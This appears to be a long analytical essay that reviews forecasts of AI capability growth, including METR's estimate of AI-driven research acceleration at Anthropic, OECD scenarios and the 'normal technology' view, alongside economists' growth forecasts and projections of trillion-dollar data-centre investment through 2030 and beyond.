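New evidence from Anthropic prompted the November revision. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

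METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Doubling the rate of exponential growth squares the annual factor, so if effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would now grow a hundredfold.

The published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

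*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of today's acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that they cover the analysis of bottlenecks.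 The claims that matter most for whether the loop will continue therefore have the least public support. METR did see the redacted evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a different explanation: progress jumped once, with the company's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. The difference matters for 2030 because a single jump brings all later milestones forward by the same amount, while a higher growth rate brings milestones forward by more the later they are.

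A new technique can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. For example, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The arrival of these models does not easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025, however, because they first appeared during METR's comparison period.

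### How much faster do researchers work?

If METR and Cotra are both right, Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. But in August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI only doubled the speed of coding, the part of research where it helps most. To reach ten times by the end of October, the gain in speed would have had to rise from 100% to 900%, doubling more than three times in under three months. His estimate was probably too low, but METR's could also be too high, or Cotra's formula could overstate the labour needed.

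Code output does not settle how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A doubling by early summer is consistent with a strong trend but well short of a tenfold increase.

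### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI is automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could do much of that work without speeding up overall progress if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. His statement is therefore compatible with the October report, which is the better evidence because it addresses the growth rate directly.

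Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google has. In that case its lead should widen quickly, since each year it would make about two years of progress at the old rate. If its lead does not widen, either other developers are speeding up too or METR's estimate is too high.

### The November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's results, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI is currently progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. That is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in August the group had judged that the scenario was running faster than reality. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

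All the contributors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They compared several methods of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
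| Research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The methods make different assumptions about growth. The AI Futures Model includes the feedback loop, so its growth rate rises. The research-taste method holds the recent, faster pace constant and still reaches the milestone in 2027, so the forecast does not depend entirely on further acceleration. For the forecast to hold, the recent pace must be real and the estimate of how far AI still has to go must be good.

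The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic and several use the same METR estimate. The earliest date comes from keeping only runs that were very unlikely under the model three months earlier. The date moves later when the group also requires those runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The contributors published quickly and could not work out why their model had been wrong, so a large revision in either direction would not be surprising.

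### From 2027 to 2040

If AI progress ran at a steady twice its old pace from December 2026, capabilities that the old trend would reach at the end of 2030 would arrive by the end of 2028, and those it would reach at the end of 2040 would arrive by the end of 2033. If the acceleration compounds, the dates are much earlier, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

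The economic version of the loop works through investment. In 2025 Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published GATE, a model of AI automation and economic growth. In GATE, investment pays for chips and for better hardware and software, which raise effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, output rises, and investors can put part of the extra output into more compute. This loop would probably take longer to accelerate than a software loop, because it depends on building factories, data centres and power supply, while a software loop could run inside one company on chips it already owns.

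The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which may not hold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. The AI Futures Project itself wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, the subject of its *AI 2040: Plan A*. While preparing that plan, the group changed its forecasting model to simulate the leading developer's training runs and estimate how limits on compute would affect progress. In the revised version, better algorithms raise capability only once a developer has trained an AI model with them, so a limit on training compute slows the software loop as well.

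## The view that growth will slow or that its effects will spread gradually

People who expect less from AI by 2030 than Epoch AI or the AI Futures Project usually think either that AI capability will level off or that it will keep rising, perhaps very fast, while companies and public institutions take decades to adopt the technology.

Either claim could be true without the other. Firms would still take years to find uses for existing models if those models stopped improving, and a new drug would need years of clinical trials however fast models improved. A projection of benchmark scores depends mostly on whether improvement slows, while a projection of economic growth or jobs also depends on how quickly the effects spread.

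### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 cover the whole range of views on AI capability. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues built them in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) by reviewing evidence up to October 2025, interviewing nine AI experts and extending past trends. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The experts' own expectations for 2030 matched the middle two scenarios, though all of the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

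Each scenario makes a different assumption about how time horizons will grow. For software, the time horizon starts at 137 minutes and doubles every seven months. For driving without human help, it starts at 93 minutes and doubles every 20 months.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software, mid-2030 | Driving, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 hours |
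| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 10 hours |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays constant | 24 days | 1 day |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | 1 day |

These are 24-hour days, so 24 days means 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

Only the third scenario is exponential, with software horizons growing 3.3× a year. In the second, growth slows from that rate to about 1.5× a year by 2030 but never stops. If growth kept slowing by the same rule after 2030, software horizons would reach 24 days in late 2039, about nine years later than in the third scenario. A slowdown of this kind therefore delays very capable AI but does not rule it out by 2040.

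The fourth scenario can't be extended that far. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at a one-month horizon and call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. With a 30% reduction the scenario would arrive in 2027, with 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration it could still arrive by 2037.

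### Why progress could stall

In the stall scenario, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The OECD paper gives several possible causes. Larger models or more training on reasoning might stop producing gains, or developers might run out of data or computing power. Investment could fall sharply. Public caution or government policy could also halt development, with or without a technical limit. A technical limit would cause a lasting plateau only if researchers failed to find a way around it, such as a new design as important as the transformer.

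One of these causes is a limit on the compute available for reasoning training, which developers had been increasing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that during 2026 the compute used for reasoning training would approach the total available for all training, and could then grow only about fourfold a year. Anyone who thought reasoning training accounted for most AI progress therefore had reason to expect slower progress in 2026.

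The main argument against a complete stall is that many innovations have improved algorithms over a long period. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to predict text at a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer accounted for more than 10% of that gain, but most of it came from other innovations, many of them small. A single missing breakthrough would therefore slow progress rather than end it.

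### How 2026 bears on the stall scenario

AI capabilities have not plateaued at their 2025 level. The plateau scenario allows one more doubling of the time horizon, which would take about three months at METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days. METR's November findings on public models and on Anthropic suggest that rapid improvement is continuing.

In the stall scenario, AI can do only "some university level mathematics" in 2030, and in the "progress slows" scenario it reaches at most researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by then. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

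Investment has not fallen either. The OECD paper cites a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest a total of $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. The commonly cited estimate for American hyperscalers is now $794 billion for 2026 alone.

A narrower stall remains possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe one in which AI gets better at mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but the skill does not carry over to other work. The Riemann proof is compatible with such a stall.

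The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his team at Princeton University tested models released over about two years and found some evidence of uneven progress. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability, which includes consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check everything it does.

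A plateau could also come later. The OECD paper mentions that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, well above its 2025 level. The five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* fall under slowed, continued and rapidly accelerating progress, with no separate category for a halt. These three categories are more useful for planning after 2026 than a plateau at the 2025 level.

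### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread gradually, with or without a plateau. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. They use the word to mean that people can keep control of the technology and that its effects spread through society at the pace of institutional change. They still expect those effects to be transformative, over decades.

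Narayanan and Kapoor's essay divides the development and spread of AI into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't speed up the whole process by the same amount. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

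Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them. They also point out that technical progress is easier to predict than its consequences. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded.

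Software engineering is the best early test of this view, because coding agents have spread quickly and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan by writing and debugging code, and delivering a product that engineers can maintain and answer for. AI shrinks the middle layer but leaves the other two largely intact.

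According to Narayanan, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies by September 2026, but those companies were releasing software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. He expects the same pattern in most office jobs, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.

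In his July keynote, Narayanan argued that the economic effects of AI hardly depend on further progress. He said today's models could already transform the economy, and that the remaining barriers include unreliability, regulation, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, and professional knowledge that isn't written down. In his view, people would gradually remove these barriers over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving. On that schedule, AI would change the economy little by 2030 but a good deal by 2040.

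Supporters of this view partly acknowledge its limits. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

His doubts about AI's creativity have held up less well. In July he said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow fields. The Riemann proof came four months later, and although mathematics may be an exception because proofs are easy to check, it is now a much larger exception than it was in July.

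The human bottleneck is also partly a choice. Narayanan calls it "a good thing" because it keeps people in control, and he wants governments to regulate research that runs without human involvement. If companies gain an advantage by removing people from the process and governments allow it, the bottleneck may end sooner than the framework implies.

### How unautomated tasks limit output

Economists argue more generally that when every product requires several kinds of work, total output depends on the slowest kind, however fast the others become.

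Suppose a piece of software takes 30 hours: 10 to decide what to build, 10 to write the code and 10 to test and deliver it. This matches Narayanan's estimate that coding was about a third of the work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 21 hours and the engineer can complete 1.43 times as many projects. If coding takes no time at all, the project still takes 20 hours, and output rises by a factor of 1.5. More generally, if AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the greatest possible increase in output is

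1/(1 − a)

The maximum is 3× when AI does two-thirds of the work, 10× when it does 90%, and 100× when it does 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the maximum far more than going from zero to 90% does.

The formula allows for fast growth as well as slow growth. If AI's share of the work rose from nothing to one-third over 20 years, output per worker would grow by about 2% a year. If it rose to 90% over the same period, output per worker would grow by about 12% a year. The disagreement is therefore about how fast the unautomated share will shrink and whether some of it will remain indefinitely.

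The example also assumes that people can't substitute one kind of work for another. In a real economy they can to some extent, by buying more of what AI makes cheap. But as automated goods get cheaper, they often take up a smaller share of spending, and slow-growing sectors make up more of the total. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of how much AI will add to the annual growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

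| Estimate | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5–1.3 |

These figures depend on which tasks AI could do when the economists made their calculations. Aghion and Bunel's range uses estimates of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with additional software. Acemoglu's result is low partly because he judged that AI could not yet reliably automate many of the tasks open to it. The estimates are reasonable for the spread of 2023's technology, but they leave out most of the capability growth that other projections to 2030 assume.

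### What economists expect if AI progress is very fast

Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about capability and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

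Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first given everything they believed and then under each of three scenarios for AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
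- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely anyone would use it, so respondents had to judge the speed of adoption themselves.

Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, the same as every other group's. That is above the usual government and private baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but well within the historical range.

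Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, puts American output in 2050 at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the baseline. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. Economists attributed about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to some 10 million jobs.

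They were much less certain about the rapid scenario than about the baseline. Their 80% intervals for 2050 ran from 1% to 7% for annual growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. AI experts and superforecasters were only slightly more optimistic about growth, and the median across all the expert groups was around 4%.

In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, and sectors where human labour would remain a bottleneck. Several doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

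The survey closed before most of the AI progress of 2026, so 14% may now be too low a probability for the rapid scenario. But even if economists now gave that scenario a 50% chance and held the same views about its effects, their growth forecast would rise only from 2.5% to roughly 2.9%. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

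### The case for much faster growth

Economists who expect much faster growth reply that the bottleneck argument holds only while some essential tasks still need people. In an ordinary economy, investment can double the number of machines but not the number of workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. If machines can do all the work, investment also increases the supply of labor, and this limit on growth disappears.

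Automating research would add a second feedback loop. Karger and colleagues summarise models, reviewed by Trammell and Korinek in 2023, in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, higher output also pays for more ideas, so growth can become faster than exponential. In a 2024 model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

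The survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts relied on a similar argument. They expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would outweigh an ageing population and political obstacles. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

This case better supports a claim about what could happen than a forecast for a particular date. In a 2024 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They also listed regulation and physical limits among the things that could prevent such growth.

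Recent forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner are mostly about capability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. At the start of 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. But the survey's rapid scenario describes roughly that kind of AI in 2030, and the median economist still expected 3.5% growth under that scenario. Evidence of faster AI progress will not change that growth forecast much unless it also shows that AI is taking over the tasks that now limit output.

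The assumed growth rate makes a large difference to projections for 2040. Over ten years, the economy would grow by 28% at 2.5% a year, by 41% at 3.5% a year, and by about 160% at the 10% a year that Sevilla and Edelman expect once AI can do all cognitive work.

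## How trillion-dollar investment projections are built and whether revenue can pay for them

Epoch AI expects the largest AI cluster of 2030 to cost about $200 billion. Most published projections of total industry-wide spending to 2030 or 2031 lie between $5 trillion and $8 trillion. A common method is to estimate how many chips companies will buy, then add the buildings and electricity those chips need.

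### Rebuilding Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion

Lee and Greenbaum's May 2026 baseline for Goldman Sachs scales up Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales to cover all suppliers. They attribute 75% of all spending on AI computing to Nvidia, so they count $133 of total hardware spending for every $100 of Nvidia's sales.

They treat all of this hardware as Nvidia's Rubin processor, which draws 3 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads add a fifth, bringing the total to 3.6 kilowatts per chip. They assume that a data centre costs $15 million per megawatt and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. They also assume that 15% of the space in 2026 is in existing buildings, which add nothing to the total cost. Combining these assumptions in the simplest way gives the cost of installing one chip.

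| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and share of server | | $80,500 |
| Data centre | 3.6 kW at $15 million per MW, 85% of it new | $45,900 |
| Power supply | 3.6 kW at $2,500 per kW | $9,000 |
| Total | | $135,400 |

At these prices, $133 of hardware needs $76 of buildings and $15 of power supply, so $100 of Nvidia sales corresponds to $224 of investment. The $765 billion projected for 2026 therefore implies Nvidia sales of about $340 billion. By 2031, with 30% of the space in existing buildings, $100 of sales corresponds to $211 of investment. The $1.6 trillion projected for that year implies sales of about $760 billion.

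The projection is therefore a forecast of one company's sales, rising about 17% a year, multiplied by a little more than two.

The projected growth is also uneven. If spending rose from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion at a steady 16% a year, spending over the six years would total about $6.9 trillion. The stated total is $7.6 trillion, so growth must start above 16% and fall below it before 2031.

### Four assumptions that change the total

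Lee and Greenbaum consider the useful life of AI chips the most influential assumption. Estimates usually range from four to six years, compared with about 20 for a data centre and 25 or more for power equipment. Keeping $3 trillion worth of chips in service costs $750 billion a year if they last four years, but $500 billion if they last six.

Nvidia releases a new design every year, and a chip that still works may not be worth running once a much better one is available. But companies can move older chips to less demanding work. Rental prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100, released in 2020 and 2022, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. The shortage of chips may be keeping those prices high, so they are weak evidence of how long a chip will stay useful once supply improves.

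The cost of buildings is easier to test. An ordinary cloud data centre cost about $10 million per megawatt, while a new AI data centre costs $15 million to $20 million. Lee and Greenbaum try values from $11 million to $19 million. In the calculation above, moving from the middle of that range to either end changes the six-year total by about $650 billion (8% or 9%). Lee and Greenbaum also warn that sites less than two years old may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. If so, some buildings will need expensive changes long before they are 20 years old.

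The mix of chips matters because Nvidia's gross margin on its chips is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs roughly $25 to supply. This gives large buyers good reason to use custom chips. Suppose a quarter of hardware spending moved to chips that did the same work at half the price. If companies needed a fixed amount of computing, their hardware bill would fall by an eighth. If they spent the savings on more computing, total spending would stay the same and Nvidia would lose sales to its rivals. The baseline is closer to the second case.

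The total also depends on Nvidia's market share. If the company met its sales estimates with 65% of the market rather than 75%, the same method would give about $8.8 trillion.

Delays mostly move spending to later years. If spending stayed flat for one year and then followed the baseline a year late, the total through 2031 would be about $6.8 trillion, even with no projects cancelled. Long delays could do more damage by making investors doubt that revenue will arrive in time. Lee and Greenbaum think the industry is still closer to the harmless case, in which spending is only postponed, though "the buffer is not wide". Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

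### How the main projections compare

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) starts with electricity rather than chip sales. McKinsey projects that the world will add 125 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, at a cost of $5.2 trillion. In its other two scenarios, adding 78 gigawatts costs $3.7 trillion and adding 205 gigawatts costs $7.9 trillion.

McKinsey's central scenario works out at about $42 billion per gigawatt, and the rebuilt Goldman calculation at about $38 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, the consultancy Bain projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion for nearly 150 gigawatts by 2030, or $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt. These firms largely agree on what a gigawatt costs, so the more important question is how many gigawatts companies will build.

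JPMorgan expects $5.5 trillion of AI-related investment through 2030, according to Estrada's *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (2026). Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) gives an annual figure for all data centres, including those that do no AI work. PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026) covers buildings and computing equipment in 46 countries and territories.

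| Publisher | What it counts | Period | Projection | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | AI chips, buildings and power, worldwide | 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion in total | Earns fees from raising money for companies |
| McKinsey | AI data centres, worldwide | 2025–2030 | $5.2 trillion in total | Advises companies on what to build |
| JPMorgan | AI-related investment, worldwide | Through 2030 | $5.5 trillion in total | Arranges and sells debt |
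| Dell'Oro Group | All data centres, worldwide | 2030 | Over $3 trillion a year | Sells market research to the industry |
| PwC | Data-centre buildings and equipment | 2026–2050 | $31.6 trillion in total | Advises investors in infrastructure |

All five publishers benefit when clients take the build-out seriously, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about high totals. But this shared interest can't explain why they disagree so much.

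The widest disagreement is between PwC and Dell'Oro, which published within weeks of each other. The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers to Draw $31.6 Trillion Through 2050, PwC Says* gives PwC's figure for 2030 as $1.1 trillion, little more than a third of Dell'Oro's. PwC's figure excludes inflation, but adding back five years of inflation at 3% would raise it only to about $1.3 trillion. PwC also starts lower, at about $800 billion in 2026, compared with just over $1 trillion for Dell'Oro. Most of the gap comes from growth, which is 8% a year in PwC's projection and about 30% in Dell'Oro's.

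PwC's total for 2050 ranges from about $22 trillion if companies adopt AI slowly to almost $50 trillion if they adopt it quickly. In a separate scenario, tighter export controls on chips cut annual investment to about half the central forecast by 2030 and cut the total to about $25.5 trillion.

### Recent growth compared with projected growth

The hyperscalers' capital spending was $154 billion in 2023, according to the asset manager Vanguard. It grew 56% to $241 billion in 2024, 73% to $416 billion in 2025, and 87% to $777 billion in 2026, with the last months of 2026 estimated. The growth rate rose each year, so spending has grown faster than exponentially over this period.

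However, the boom has lasted only three years, and three years of data are a poor guide to the next four. From 2020 to 2023 the same companies increased their spending by only 17% a year on average, and in 2023 they cut it slightly.

Analysts' consensus is that annual spending will grow about 42% in 2027, to about $1.1 trillion, and then 3% a year, reaching about $1.2 trillion by the end of the decade. If spending instead grew 87% a year, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2030 and about $4,900 trillion in 2040, roughly forty times the size of today's world economy.

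| Projection | Growth per year to 2030 | Growth per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, if the 2026 rate continued | 87% | 87% |
| Hyperscalers, analysts' consensus | 11% | – |
| Dell'Oro Group, all data centres | About 30% | – |
| Gartner, AI providers | 17% | – |
| Lee and Greenbaum | 16%, to 2031 | 5% for computing, after 2031 |
| PwC, after inflation | 8% | 2.5% |

Every projection in the table assumes that growth falls far below its recent rate before 2030, and the two that continue past 2031 assume that it falls again. At PwC's rate, investment in 2040 would be about $1.4 trillion in today's money. If Lee and Greenbaum's 5% applied to buildings and power as well as computing, investment in 2040 would be about $2.5 trillion.

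PwC expects the boom to outlast construction, unlike earlier infrastructure booms, because owners will have to replace chips every few years. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% of the investment today, and PwC projects that their share will reach 93% in 2050. Replacement explains why spending could stay high after 2030, but not why growth should slow so abruptly before then.

Analysts may have little information to work from. Companies give figures for the current year and, by October, hints about the next. The consensus also follows an S-curve, with the fastest growth at present and a ceiling not far above today's level. Fitted S-curves tend to place both there whether or not growth is about to slow.

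The latest results show no clear sign that spending is leveling off. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year, $720 billion to $740 billion, leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. If spending grew another 22% instead, the four companies would spend about $770 billion for the year.

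These totals are slightly lower than Vanguard's partly because Fitzgerald leaves out Oracle. The July estimate from FactSet, a financial data firm, was near $800 billion because it also counts finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

Gartner's forecast for the wider AI market assumes that fast growth continues for at least a year. Gartner expects total AI spending of $4 trillion in 2027 (Shepherd, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*). In May it forecast $2.59 trillion for 2026, 47% more than in 2025 (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026*). The 2027 forecast is 54% above that figure and 48% above the $2.7 trillion that IANS reported for 2026, so neither comparison shows a marked slowdown from 2026's 47% growth.

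### How forecasters have revised their figures

Forecasters have repeatedly raised their estimates. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* came out in February 2025, and a year later the firm expected spending to pass that mark in 2026. Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030* describes Dell'Oro's January 2026 forecast, which implied growth of about 14% a year from 2026. By July, the forecast for 2030 was over $3 trillion.

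Dell'Oro gives three reasons for the last revision: companies plan to spend more, it expects data centres to have more electricity, and components cost more. It does not say how much each contributes. Higher costs would explain the whole change only if the same data-centre capacity cost about 76% more than in the January forecast. If costs rose 20%, the volume of construction and equipment would still have to be 47% higher than forecast in January. If costs rose 40%, it would have to be 26% higher.

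Memory prices have risen the most noticeably of any component's. Micron, a memory chip maker, reported in June that its quarterly revenue had risen 346% in a year and its profit nearly fifteenfold. Gartner expects memory prices to push up the cost of AI servers in 2027 as well.

Lee and Greenbaum nevertheless concluded in May that neither the amount of memory per chip nor swings in memory prices would change the long-run total much. They expected memory makers to expand production until prices returned to normal. If they are right, expensive memory inflates spending in 2026 and 2027 but should have little effect on 2030, and most of Dell'Oro's revision reflects more construction. If memory stays scarce, the $3 trillion Dell'Oro projects will buy less computing than it would at normal memory prices.

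Price rises can also distort the growth rate. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), a summary of the firm's research, notes that some customers bought early to avoid higher prices later in 2026. Those purchases raise growth in 2026 and lower it in 2027.

Bain has made the largest revision. In September 2025 it thought annual investment in data centres might reach $500 billion by 2030 (Mitchell, 2025, *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*). Its 2026 report gives $1.5 trillion by 2031. JPMorgan made a much smaller change, from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion.

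McKinsey's 2025 projection also quickly became outdated. Its central scenario was $5.2 trillion of investment in AI data centres worldwide over about five years. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts the consensus forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle alone at $5.3 trillion by 2030, although some of that is unrelated to AI.

The revisions have all been upward because forecasters expected growth to slow and it sped up instead. This is a reason to suspect that the current consensus for 2030 is too low. But forecasts can be too low every year until growth stops, so the past revisions don't show that spending will keep growing at 87%.

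### How much revenue the investment needs

Customers have to pay for these data centres eventually, but AI revenue is harder to count than spending. One narrow measure is what companies pay to rent AI computing. Gartner (2026) forecasts that this will be $42 billion in 2026, up 96% from 2025, and $66 billion in 2027. These amounts are small beside $777 billion of capital spending, but they leave out most of what the data centres earn. For instance, Meta uses AI to sell advertising, and Microsoft and Google sell it as part of their software.

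The companies that develop AI models have grown faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the leading developers' revenues were doubling or tripling each year, and members of the AI Futures Project estimate that the leading developer's revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. If growth continued at these rates, today's spending would soon be modest compared with revenue. Forecasts for the whole market are much lower.

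Gartner calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investment, financing costs and a 12% return on capital. It forecasts that they will receive at most $3.6 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports the gap as $4.9 trillion.

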